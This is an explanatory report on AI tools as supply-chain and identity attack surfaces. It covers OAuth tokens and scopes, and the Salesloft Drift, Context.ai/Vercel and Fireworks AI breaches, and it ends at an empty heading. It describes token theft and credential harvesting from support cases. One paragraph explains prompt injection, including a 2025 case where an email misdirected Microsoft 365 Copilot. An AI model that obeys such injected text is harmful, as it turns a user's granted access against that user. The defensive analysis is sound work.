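# AI tools as a supply-chain and identity attack surface in organisations

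## How AI tools get access to an organisation's systems

An AI tool needs access to an organisation's data before it can do much useful work for it. A chatbot on a public website can answer from its training alone, but an assistant that summarises customer emails has to read the mailbox. An AI agent, which takes actions through tools as well as producing text, may also need to send replies, change records or run code. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Fisher (2026) described enterprises as rapidly deploying such agents. Each connection to an organisation's systems adds to its attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can get in or take data out.

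Attackers can exploit these connections using methods that long predate AI. In a supply-chain attack, they reach the target through a supplier, component or update that it trusts. In an identity attack, they use a valid account or credential, so their requests look like a legitimate user's. AI tools combine the two risks because the supplier usually holds a credential for the customer's data. It is unclear whether AI also gives attackers a way in that older software did not.

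### The suppliers behind one feature

A company that buys an assistant to summarise incoming customer emails, for example, signs a contract with one vendor, the maker of the application, and its staff see one product. That product may depend on several other suppliers.

The application runs on the vendor's servers and has permission to read the mailbox. It may call a plugin to fetch messages or look up the sender in the customer database. Many plugins are now MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common plugin standard. Whoever runs the server can often see the data that passes through it, and the server may need its own credentials for the systems it connects to.

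The vendor's developers probably did not write all the code that combines the email, the instructions and the tool results into a request to the model. They would normally install a framework package, a library that they download from a public registry and update from time to time. The package runs inside the application with the application's access, so a harmful version needs no password or permission from the customer.

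Some vendors then send the request to the model through an AI gateway, software that sits between an organisation's applications and several model APIs (the interfaces through which programs use a model) and usually stores the keys to all of them. The gateway forwards the text to an inference provider, a company that runs AI models and sells access to them through an API. The provider ordinarily has to process the email in readable form to summarise it. The model itself is a file of numerical weights, which the provider may have trained or downloaded from another developer.

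Not every feature has all these links. A large vendor may run the application, the gateway and the model itself, while a small one may buy in nearly everything except the user interface. An attacker's gain depends on which link they control. Someone who controls the package can run code inside the application, while someone who controls the gateway may get keys that work at several providers.

### Keys, tokens and service accounts

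AI tools connect to an organisation's systems with the same kinds of credentials that ordinary cloud software has used for years. These credentials are used for authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation, which determines what that person or program may do. For example, an employee authenticates with a password and a code from a phone, and an authorisation rule lets them read the support mailbox but not the payroll folder.

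The simplest credential between programs is an API key, a secret string that lets whoever holds it use a service. The application vendor might create one on the inference provider's website, store it in the gateway and send it with every request. The provider checks the key and bills the account it belongs to. Many keys never expire unless someone sets an expiry date, and developers sometimes leave copies in source code, where anyone who obtains the code can read them.

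An AI tool can get access to a customer's mailbox through an OAuth grant, a permission from a user or administrator that lets one application act on data in another without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the published standard for delegated access on the web, lists drawbacks of password sharing that OAuth avoids. With a shared password, the outside application has to store the password and gets far more access than it needs, and the owner cannot cut off one application without cutting off all of them.

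The grant gives the application tokens. *Protecting Online Identity, Access Tokens* (gHale, 2026) described a token as a snippet of information that identifies a user and the resources open to that user, such as an inbox or contacts. The application uses a short-lived access token to reach the data and a refresh token to get new access tokens. It sends the refresh token only to the server that issues tokens, not to the server that holds the data.

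Each access token has a scope, the list of things it allows its holder to do. An assistant that only summarises mail needs a scope for reading it, but not for sending or deleting it. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft that would replace the 2012 standard, leaves each service to define its own scopes. An organisation can therefore restrict an assistant's access to mail only as finely as its mail provider's scopes allow.

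Some software works with no user present. A nightly job that sorts the day's complaints, for example, may run under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Service accounts, tokens and agents' own identities are all non-human identities. OAuth lets a program of this kind get an access token by presenting its own credentials, with no user interaction. A phone code cannot protect such an account in the usual way, because nobody is there to type it in.

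Least privilege is the rule that an identity gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guideline for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, requires conforming services that issue tokens to limit each token's scope to the minimum needed for the intended operation. NIST (2026) announced the final guideline on 15 September 2026. In practice, incentives often favour wider access. A vendor that asks for wide scopes at the start can add features later without asking again, and an employee who wants the tool's summaries has little reason to study the list of permissions it requests.

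### What happens when an employee clicks "Allow"

Suppose an employee connects the assistant to a work mailbox. On screen this takes a few seconds. Behind the screen, the usual form of OAuth runs as follows:

1. The assistant sends the employee's browser to the mail provider's authorisation server, the server that issues tokens. The request includes the assistant's identifier, the scopes it wants and the web address to which the browser should return.
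2. The employee logs in to the authorisation server, with a second factor if the company requires one. The assistant receives neither the password nor the code. An employee who has already logged in that day may skip this step.
3. The server displays the access that the assistant wants, and the employee clicks "Allow". Some organisations reserve this decision for an administrator, who may be able to approve the assistant for all staff at once.
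4. The server sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorisation code. The code works once, and Hardt recommended a maximum life of ten minutes.
5. The assistant's own server sends the code to the authorisation server, together with proof of the assistant's identity, and receives an access token and often a refresh token.
6. The assistant presents the access token to the mail server, which checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and then returns the emails.
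7. When the access token expires, the assistant presents the refresh token and receives a new access token. The employee sees nothing.

The assistant can keep fetching mail and renewing its token long after the employee has closed the browser. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommended that access tokens generally last no more than an hour, but they allowed refresh tokens to last longer. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a service that keeps extending a refresh token as long as the application uses it at least once every seven days. Under that policy, an assistant that checks the mailbox daily keeps its access until someone withdraws it.

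### Why a stolen token works without a password

The employee logged in once, at the authorisation server, and the mail server now accepts a token in place of that login. Ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who has one can use it just as the rightful holder can. An attacker who copies an access token from the assistant vendor's database can use it to retrieve the employee's emails from the mail server. A second factor does not stop this, because the attacker does not have to log in. Changing the employee's password may not help either, because providers differ on whether a new password cancels existing tokens.

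A refresh token is more useful to an attacker than an access token because it can be used to get new access tokens. However, an application that has its own credentials must present them with the refresh token. Hardt pointed out that after a theft, the service can therefore disable the application or change its credentials, which is much faster than revoking every refresh token individually. This safeguard is weaker when the attacker has broken into the application's server, because the server may hold both the application's credentials and its customers' tokens.

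A stronger remedy is the sender-constrained token, which works only if the program presenting it also proves that it knows a particular secret, so a copy of the token alone is useless. Hardt and colleagues recommend such tokens but do not require them. Short lifetimes also help, but a stolen access token may still work until it expires. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without consulting a central record, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledged that such systems cannot always cancel a token immediately and everywhere.

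### The older breach patterns

Organisations lost data through suppliers and credentials well before they adopted AI tools. Three patterns from that period serve as a baseline for the AI cases of 2025 and 2026.

In a **tampered update**, the attacker alters a supplier's software and the supplier unknowingly delivers it. Russia's foreign intelligence service hid code in 2020 updates from SolarWinds, a Texas maker of network-management software. According to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), a post by the US congressional watchdog GAO, the company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and the attackers pursued a smaller, high-value group of them.

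Attackers can use **stolen integration tokens**, which customers have granted to a connected service, to open the customers' data elsewhere. GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) reported that an attacker had used tokens belonging to Heroku and Travis CI to download private code from dozens of organisations. Developers connect both services to GitHub, a code-hosting site. GitHub did not believe the tokens came from its own systems, because it kept no usable copies there.

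A credential is **exposed** if it has leaked and **over-permissioned** if it gives access to more than it should. Galluzzo and Regenscheid described a case with both faults. Attackers obtained a signing key, the secret used to mark tokens as genuine, which a cloud vendor had inadvertently exposed. The key was meant only for commercial customers, but faulty checks let the attackers use it to access government email as well. They stole over 60,000 emails from one agency.

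These patterns describe how an attacker gets in, but real attacks combine them, and much of the damage may come from what the attacker finds next. The SolarWinds attackers went on to forge login credentials that bypassed multifactor authentication. In the 2022 case, GitHub believed that the attacker found an Amazon Web Services API key in the downloaded code and used it to enter the systems of npm, a large registry of JavaScript packages. An attacker able to change packages there could have distributed tampered updates, but GitHub assessed that this attacker had modified none.

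**Prompt injection** is text placed where an AI system will read it, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. It may count as a fourth pattern because the attacker doesn't need to steal a credential or alter any code. The assistant already has valid access to the user's mailbox, and an incoming email may be enough to misdirect it, as researchers showed with Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025.

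### Cyber resilience

*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), NIST's engineering guide to the subject, assumes that an attacker will get in despite preventive measures and stay for a long time. It defines cyber resilience as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" attacks and other adverse conditions in systems that depend on computing resources. A resilient system may run in a degraded state after an attack, but it still performs the organisation's essential functions. In Nextgov's *NIST Updates Cyber Resiliency Guide to Account for Increasingly Sophisticated Threats* (2021), Ross compared such a system to a house where burglars who get through the front door find a vault or safe in every room.

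Many of the guide's techniques, such as segmenting a system in advance, keeping redundant components and restricting privileges, do not depend on detecting the attacker. This matters for stolen tokens because requests made with them look much like legitimate ones. Galluzzo and Regenscheid report that many real token compromises could be detected only by monitoring account activity and examining the cloud provider's logs.

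For the email assistant, prevention would include choosing a careful vendor and granting narrow scopes. Resilience also requires a plan for a breach at the vendor. The company needs to know which mailboxes the tokens open and who can revoke them, and its staff need a way to answer customers without the assistant. Ross and colleagues tie the degree of resilience to how critical the system is. A shop whose staff could read their own email for a week needs less resilience than a hospital that uses the same tool to sort urgent patient messages.

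## Salesloft Drift, 2025: stolen tokens from a sales chatbot

Salesloft, a sales-software company, owns Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and find likely buyers. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from Drift customers' accounts at Salesforce, whose database many companies use to store their contacts, sales and support requests.

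Drift held tokens for many services besides Salesforce. CyberScoop reported that Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, including ones for analytics, communications and customer support. Administrators connected Drift to Salesforce for a whole company, whereas the Context.ai case of 2026 began when one employee gave permission to an AI tool.

### How the attackers reached the tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to trace the intrusion. Mandiant dated its start to 22 March 2025, more than four months before the thefts from customers. The company, now called Clari/Salesloft, published the findings on its security page, the *Trust Center*.

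The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June. They downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They also used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, and took some stored in environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs. They then entered Drift's cloud systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and obtained the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

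According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account or Drift's AWS systems. *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (2025) reported that ShinyHunters, an extortion group, said it had found the tokens by scanning Salesloft's source code with TruffleHog, a tool that searches for secrets. Salesloft did replace secrets found in its code during the clean-up, but it says the tokens were stolen from AWS. Both accounts could be true if the code contained a key to AWS, which Salesloft has not confirmed.

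The attackers' identity is also uncertain. Google tracks them as UNC6395, and one of its analysts told Krebs on Security (2025) that there was no compelling evidence linking them to ShinyHunters. By July 2026, SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) had attributed the campaign to that group. *Cyber Threat Landscape*, a slide presentation by Voci (2026) for the network company Cloudflare, described a Russia-based actor with a possible financial motive.

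### The thefts of 8 to 18 August

In Google's advisory on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the attackers had taken large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce systems, starting no later than 8 August and continuing until at least 18 August. The attackers automated the theft with a Python program. They didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce, because each customer had already authorised Drift and the stolen tokens carried that permission.

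The attackers first ran queries to count the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a system. They then retrieved users' names, contact details and last login dates, as well as the contents of support cases. They deleted some of their query jobs afterwards, but this did not erase Salesforce's logs, so customers could still investigate.

Larsen and colleagues judged that the attackers mainly wanted to collect credentials. After exporting the records, the attackers searched them for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service in which companies store and analyse large datasets. Support cases are a good place to look because customers sometimes paste a key or a log into a request for help. The search is also easy to automate because, for example, the identifiers of long-term AWS keys start with the letters AKIA. An AWS key could give access to a company's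 servers or stored files, and a Snowflake token could give access to far more data than the support case contained. The attackers could therefore reach systems that had never been connected to Drift.

A Google Cloud spokesperson confirmed in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025) that the stolen data contained victims' secrets. There is less evidence that the attackers used them successfully. In late August, McLellan told CyberScoop that Mandiant had not seen further use of the stolen credentials in its current investigations. Cloudflare (2025) recorded one failed attempt. On 9 August, three days before the attackers entered its Salesforce system, they tested an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare suggested that it might have come from another Drift victim.

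The Drift campaign may have led to a more serious breach at Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships. Gainsight confirmed that it was a victim of the campaign, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025). That autumn, attackers used Gainsight's own connections to reach its customers' Salesforce data. ShinyHunters said that it had entered Gainsight with secrets stolen through Drift, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident*. This would be the kind of onward attack that the search for credentials was meant to enable, but the link is based on the group's word. In June 2026, an attacker also reached Salesforce through a supplier, breaching the market-intelligence company Klue and accessing its customers' sales data, according to Millward's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (2026).

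On 9 August the attackers also used tokens for the Drift Email feature to open what Larsen and colleagues called a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only accounts that users or administrators had connected to Drift. Google confirmed the email breach on 28 August, after Salesloft had said the campaign affected only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

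Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that over 700 organisations were potentially affected, which is an estimate of exposure rather than a count of confirmed thefts. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers", while ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen more than 1.5 billion records from 760 companies. By September, CyberScoop had found nearly 40 companies that had publicly said they were affected by the campaign, more than 20 of them security vendors.

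### How the companies cut off access

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens before most of the public warnings, but action on other connections took longer.

| Date in 2025 | Action | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | Salesloft issues its first alert about malicious activity | CyberScoop |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens; Salesforce removes Drift from its app marketplace | Larsen and colleagues |
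| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare | Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google announces that it has revoked the affected Drift Email tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace | Larsen and colleagues |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline | Clari/Salesloft |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back online and continues to restore its connections | Clari/Salesloft |

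The revocation on 20 August ended the attackers' access to Salesforce through Drift, according to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025). However, any password or key in the data they had already copied remained usable until its owner changed it. Salesloft also could not revoke the API keys that some customers had created to connect Drift to other services, so those customers had to cancel the keys themselves at each service.

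Some tokens still worked after they were no longer needed. The security company Zscaler stopped using Drift in July 2025 for unrelated reasons, but it left the token active and planned to retire it by the end of August. In the meantime, attackers used it to take customer details and the text of some support cases. Under the principle of least privilege, Zscaler would have revoked the token as soon as Drift no longer needed it. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that the company delayed deliberately to make sure the token was no longer in use.

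### Cloudflare and Okta

Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. In *The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers*, Cloudflare reported that the attackers entered its Salesforce system on 12 August and listed the types of record it held. Over the next two days they examined how the company's staff handled support cases and how many requests Salesforce would accept. They returned on 16 August to count the cases.

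The next day the attackers logged in from a different internet address and started a bulk export, which copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds. They deleted the export job 24 seconds later, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Salesloft and Salesforce did not tell Cloudflare about the problem until six days after the export.

The export included customers' contact details and their correspondence with support staff, but no attachments. Cloudflare searched the text for its own credentials and found 104 API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. The text may also have contained passwords or keys for other companies' services that customers had pasted in. Cloudflare disconnected all outside services from Salesforce, then reconnected them with new secrets, which it began changing weekly.

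Okta, which sells software for managing logins and identities, also used Drift with Salesforce. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that attackers tried to use a stolen Drift token on the company's Salesforce system, but failed because they connected from an unauthorised IP address (the number that identifies where an internet connection comes from). Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved addresses, so a valid token was not enough to get in.

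This restriction suits connections between programs because a supplier's servers usually have fairly stable addresses. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) noted that Drift had made its address ranges available before the attack and that Salesforce let customers enforce them. But many online services do not offer the option, and David Bradbury, Okta's security chief, told CyberScoop that setting it up could take days or weeks of testing and investigation.

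Cloudflare's records support Okta's explanation. The attackers entered its Salesforce system from two IP addresses that Clari/Salesloft lists as malicious, separately from the addresses Drift used for its own traffic. A rule accepting only Drift's addresses would have blocked the connections Cloudflare recorded. The FBI recommended address restrictions in its alert on the campaign, and Curry named them among the lessons from Zscaler's breach.

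The comparison does not show that the restriction would stop a more determined attacker. Bradbury described a "short burst of attempts" at Okta and suspected that one script had attacked many customers at once. The attackers had already been inside Drift's AWS systems, and if they could have sent their requests from there, these might have come from approved addresses. Two companies' accounts of their own defences are also not enough to calculate a success rate, which would require knowing how many of the 700 or so organisations had restricted their tokens and which of them still lost data.

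Okta also recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a form of sender-constrained token that works only with a secret key, so a copied token alone fails even from an approved address. Bradbury argued that DPoP could have prevented the central problem in this attack. That would have depended on where Drift kept the keys, since attackers who could also steal or use them could still have passed the check.

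### How much the AI mattered

Drift's AI model played no known part in the breach. The published investigations describe stolen credentials and database queries, with no sign that anyone manipulated the chatbot through its conversations. A chat window with scripted replies would have exposed the same data if it had held the same tokens. Cory Michal, security chief at the software-security company AppOmni, said in ITPro's *Warning issued to Salesforce customers after hackers stole Salesloft Drift data* that the techniques "weren't novel in terms of exploitation". They closely resemble those used in 2022 to steal private code from GitHub with tokens belonging to Heroku and Travis CI.

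Drift's permissions mattered more in this breach than its model. At Cloudflare, the stolen token let the attackers list the record types in the Salesforce system and export the text of every support case. A chatbot that helps website visitors contact a company probably doesn't need that much access. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss even if the attackers had stolen as many tokens.

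AI may have helped the attackers. The *2026 Cloudflare Threat Report* (Cloudflare, 2026) said that they used generative AI to find the most valuable database tables shortly before entering live systems. It concluded that such tools let unsophisticated attackers work in software they do not know well. Cloudflare's detailed account from September 2025 did not mention the attackers' use of AI and called the attack sophisticated. The queries it listed were mostly simple counts and requests for descriptions of the data, which an attacker could also have written from Salesforce's public documentation. AI could have sped up that work, but it would have been just as useful against a supplier whose product contained no AI.

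## Context.ai and Vercel, 2026: one employee's permission to an AI tool

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies and develops Next.js, a popular framework for building them. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had read credentials belonging to some of its customers. The attacker got in through Context.ai, an AI company whose product Vercel had never bought. A Vercel employee had signed up for the product with a work account and given it access to that account. Unlike the Drift connections, this access had no company-level approval.

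### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

The attack probably began with a malware infection in February 2026. The security company Hudson Rock reported in *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) that Lumma Stealer, a program that copies passwords and other login data, had infected a Context.ai employee's computer. The employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox, which often carry such malware. The stolen data included Google Workspace logins and keys for several developer services.

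Hudson Rock inferred the connection to the later breach. It had a record of only one such infection at Context.ai, and it considered it "highly probable" from the timing that the attacker had started there. Hudson Rock sells warnings about stolen credentials, so it had a commercial interest in this explanation. Neither Context.ai nor Vercel has confirmed it, and The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Context.ai had not said publicly how the intruder first got in.

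Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), published on 19 April, confirms the next step. The company reported that it found and stopped an intruder in its AWS environment in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some users of its consumer product. Shutting down the servers would not by itself have cancelled those tokens, because Google had issued them and might keep accepting them.

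Context.ai said the attacker appeared to have used one of the tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached an internal environment. They then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. Vercel has not explained how the attacker got from the Google account to its internal systems. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggested several possibilities, including a shared company login and passwords found in the employee's email or files.

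Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and told a "limited subset" of customers to replace their credentials. It later found a few more victims but has not published a total. It closed the incident on 16 October. At least one key may have leaked before the disclosure. According to Trend Micro, a customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, said OpenAI had warned of a leaked API key on 10 April, and that the key had never existed outside Vercel. This is one customer's report, and it does not show when Vercel learned of the breach.

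Early accounts of the timing were badly wrong. On 20 April Trend Micro reported that the intrusion had begun around June 2024 and lasted about 22 months, and marked the start date as confirmed. The next day it moved the start to February 2026, cut the duration to about two months and withdrew its description of the exposure as platform-wide. The corrected version still lists the malware infection as confirmed, based partly on Context.ai's statement, which does not mention malware.

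The least reliable claims come from a person or group using the name ShinyHunters, who offered the stolen data for $2 million. The seller claimed to have about 580 employee records, source code, and tokens for GitHub and npm. Known members of ShinyHunters denied involvement. In CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*, Google's Austin Larsen called the seller a likely imposter but considered the risk from the exposed data real.

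An attacker with working npm tokens could have published tampered updates to Vercel's packages, but Vercel checked them with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket and found no tampering. The attack still passed through two suppliers, so Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* called it a double supply-chain attack. The customers who lost credentials had trusted Vercel and may never have heard of Context.ai.

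Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had helped the attackers, because they moved quickly and knew Vercel's systems well. Vercel has published no evidence for this, and ordinary scripts can also list variables quickly.

### Sensitive and ordinary variables

Vercel's customers use environment variables to store both harmless values, such as a website's public address, and secrets, such as database passwords and API keys. Before the breach, a developer could mark a variable as "sensitive", but the setting was off by default.

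Vercel encrypted both sensitive and ordinary environment variables. According to Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, its systems could decrypt a sensitive value only while building a customer's application. Authorised people could look up an ordinary value after saving it, so the system had to decrypt it on request. Encryption therefore gave ordinary values little protection from an attacker using an employee's access. Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read any sensitive values.

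Several reports, including parts of Trend Micro's, state that Vercel stored ordinary variables unencrypted. This conflicts with Vercel's statement that the attacker decrypted them, and with Rauch's statement, which Trend Micro also reports, that Vercel encrypts all customers' variables in storage.

A developer who pasted in a payment key without changing the setting left that key readable. Vercel told customers to treat every credential stored this way as potentially exposed. Deleting the project did not remove the risk, because copied keys could still work.

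By 20 April Vercel had announced that new variables would be sensitive by default, according to The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026). It later replaced the setting with two types. Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, last updated in August 2026, tells developers to use "Config" for values they may need to read again and "Secret" for passwords, keys and tokens. At the same time, Vercel dropped a policy that had let a team force all its production variables to be sensitive, because the policy also covered harmless settings. Teams that relied on it now depend on each developer to choose the right type.

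Even secret values have to be available to the customer's running application, so an attacker who could deploy new code might be able to read them. Vercel advised customers to check their recent deployments for anything unexpected.

### What the employee allowed

The product was AI Office Suite, which Context.ai launched in June 2025 for individual consumers. Its AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could also let them act in other applications. A separate product that Context.ai sold to companies ran on the customers' own systems and was not affected.

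According to Context.ai, at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai has not published the list of scopes, so it is unclear which data the token gave access to. An agent that edits documents for its user needs some access to files, but it does not obviously need access to everything else in a work account.

Accounts also differ on how the employee connected to Context.ai. The Hacker News reported that OX Security traced the breach to the company's browser extension, which Google had removed from its Chrome store on 27 March. The extension could obtain a separate permission to read a user's Google Drive files. However, Vercel told administrators to look for a different application identifier from the one used for that permission, so the Drive access may have played no part in the breach.

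Context.ai also pointed out that Vercel's own settings had allowed an employee to grant such broad access. It had an obvious reason to share the blame, but the point is plausible because Google's default settings are permissive. Google gives administrators these choices for applications that they have not yet reviewed:

| Setting in Google Workspace | What employees can do without approval |
|---|---|
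| Allow any third-party application (the default) | Connect any application and give it data from every service that the administrator has not restricted |
| Allow sign-in only | Connect applications that ask only for a name, email address and profile picture |
| Allow no third-party applications | Connect nothing until an administrator has configured it |

The second and third settings should each have stopped an employee from giving an unreviewed tool access to work files. An administrator can also restrict individual services, such as Gmail or Drive, to applications the company has approved. Turning on that restriction also revokes the tokens of unapproved applications that are already connected. Vercel has not said which settings it used.

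Microsoft has moved towards requiring administrator approval by default. In mid-2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that users would need an administrator's consent to give third-party applications access to their files and sites. It extended the rule to email and Teams content that autumn (Microsoft, *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs*, 2025). Microsoft (2026) then extended it to further permissions for contacts and tasks from June 2026. Organisations with their own consent rules kept them, and permissions that users had already granted continued to work.

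### Grants that outlast the tool

In the Vercel breach, the employee had created a non-human identity with access to company data, and another company held its credentials. Discussions of unapproved AI tools, often called shadow AI, usually focus on a different risk, which is that employees will paste confidential text into a chatbot. Reuvein Vinokurov, technology chief of the access-management company Unixi, argued in *The Anatomy of a Shadow AI Supply-Chain Breach* (2026), on Paganini's site Security Affairs, that the main danger of such tools is their broad permissions rather than their use of machine learning. Unixi sells controls for this problem, but the known facts of the breach support his argument. Nothing in Vercel's or Context.ai's account suggests that anyone manipulated Context.ai's agents.

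A company's usual supplier checks can easily miss a tool like this. Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, so its purchasing staff had nothing to review. Network monitoring may not help either, because the application connects directly to Google's servers without needing to go through the employee's laptop. The identity system does record the grant. Google's administrator console lists the applications that have accessed company data, how many people use each one and which services it has requested.

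These lists tend to grow. Jaime Blasco, technology chief of Nudge Security, which sells software for managing such connections, told Pages (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, that people try a tool, forget about it and eventually leave the company, while the grant remains. The tool's maker can still hold a working token months later. If an attacker breaks into the maker's systems then, an employee who has forgotten the tool has no reason to connect the news with their work account.

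Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) cites Google's documentation that a refresh token stops working after six months without use, and that a password change cancels a token that covers Gmail. Trend Micro's claim that OAuth tokens survive password changes is therefore too simple, although a token that covers only Drive files could survive one. A background agent avoids the six-month limit by keeping its token in use, and an attacker who has stolen the token may do the same.

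Tightening the rules for new grants may also leave existing grants in place. According to Microsoft's *Configure user consent*, changes to the consent settings apply only to future grants, and administrators must review and revoke existing ones separately. Trend Micro recommended revoking any Google application that nobody had used for 90 days. That would remove many forgotten tools, but not those that keep running unattended.

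### Central approval or a ban

A company could easily block every outside AI tool with Google's strictest setting, and doing so would probably have prevented this breach. That might be a reasonable choice for a small company that holds very sensitive data and has nobody to review applications.

Employees want these tools because they save time. If the company blocks them on work accounts, some people will probably open a personal account and upload the files by hand. That avoids giving the tool lasting access to the whole work account, but the company can no longer see what employees have shared or cancel the access. A ban also blocks low-risk applications that need only a name and email address to log someone in.

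With central approval, an employee can request a tool and an administrator decides what it can access. Google's *Approval workflow for enterprise users to request access to unconfigured apps* (2025) introduced a request button, partly so that blocked employees would not be stuck. The administrator can limit an application to specified scopes instead of accepting everything it asks for. If Vercel had approved AI Office Suite this way, the stolen token might have given access to only a few document functions rather than whatever "Allow All" covered. Vercel would also have known that Context.ai was a supplier and could have asked it about security incidents.

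Approval requires someone to read the requests, and an overworked administrator may approve them by habit. In Google's system, each decision applies to a whole organisational unit, so approving one person's request can give an entire department access to a tool. Even a careful reviewer in 2025 could not have foreseen a malware infection at Context.ai in February 2026. Approval therefore works best when scopes are narrow and each grant has a review date.

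SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) accepts that the employee's grant was too broad, but argues that the whole chain of access matters more than any one link. An attacker who tricked the same employee into revealing a password might have followed much the same route from the Google account to customers' keys. Trend Micro found a close precedent in the 2023 breach of CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. Malware on an employee's device stole a login session, which the attacker used to enter internal systems and copy customers' secrets. The CircleCI breach involved no AI tool, but in both cases the attacker reached many customers' secrets through one employee's account.

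## Fireworks AI, 2026: a breach at a model provider that reached its customers

Fireworks AI is an inference provider that sells access to open models, whose weights anyone can download. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In October 2026 attackers got into its systems twice. The ride-hailing company Uber, the workspace-software maker Notion, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, later disclosed losses of their own. Unlike Vercel, which had no contract with Context.ai, these three customers had chosen Fireworks as a supplier and deliberately given it data or keys.

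### The two October intrusions

On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. According to the company's first bulletin, as summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had reached environment variables used in evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts, including API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. An evaluation job runs a model on test questions and scores the answers. It may need a credential to fetch the questions from the customer's storage or to have another company's model do the scoring. When it issued the bulletin, Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the prompts and answers passing through its service).

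The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October. The next day an intruder reached Fireworks' development machines through the provider and ran an unauthorised workload, which led to further losses of customer data.

Fireworks disclosed the second intrusion on 9 November, in an update that also reported more extensive losses than before. It had hired Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attackers had accessed account and billing information, including invoices and payment history. For a smaller set of accounts, they had also accessed secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Fireworks said it did not store payment card numbers and had found no impact on its inference product, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses*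 (2026).

Fireworks has not explained how the intruder first obtained its internal credentials. It said only that a "limited" number of accounts were affected, and it's unclear what the unauthorised workload did or how it led to the loss of customer data. The company blamed a financially motivated group engaged in LLMjacking, the resale of stolen access to AI models, and linked its breaches to a wider series of such attacks. No group had claimed the theft by mid-November (Stan, 2026, *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*).

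### Uber's driving-licence images

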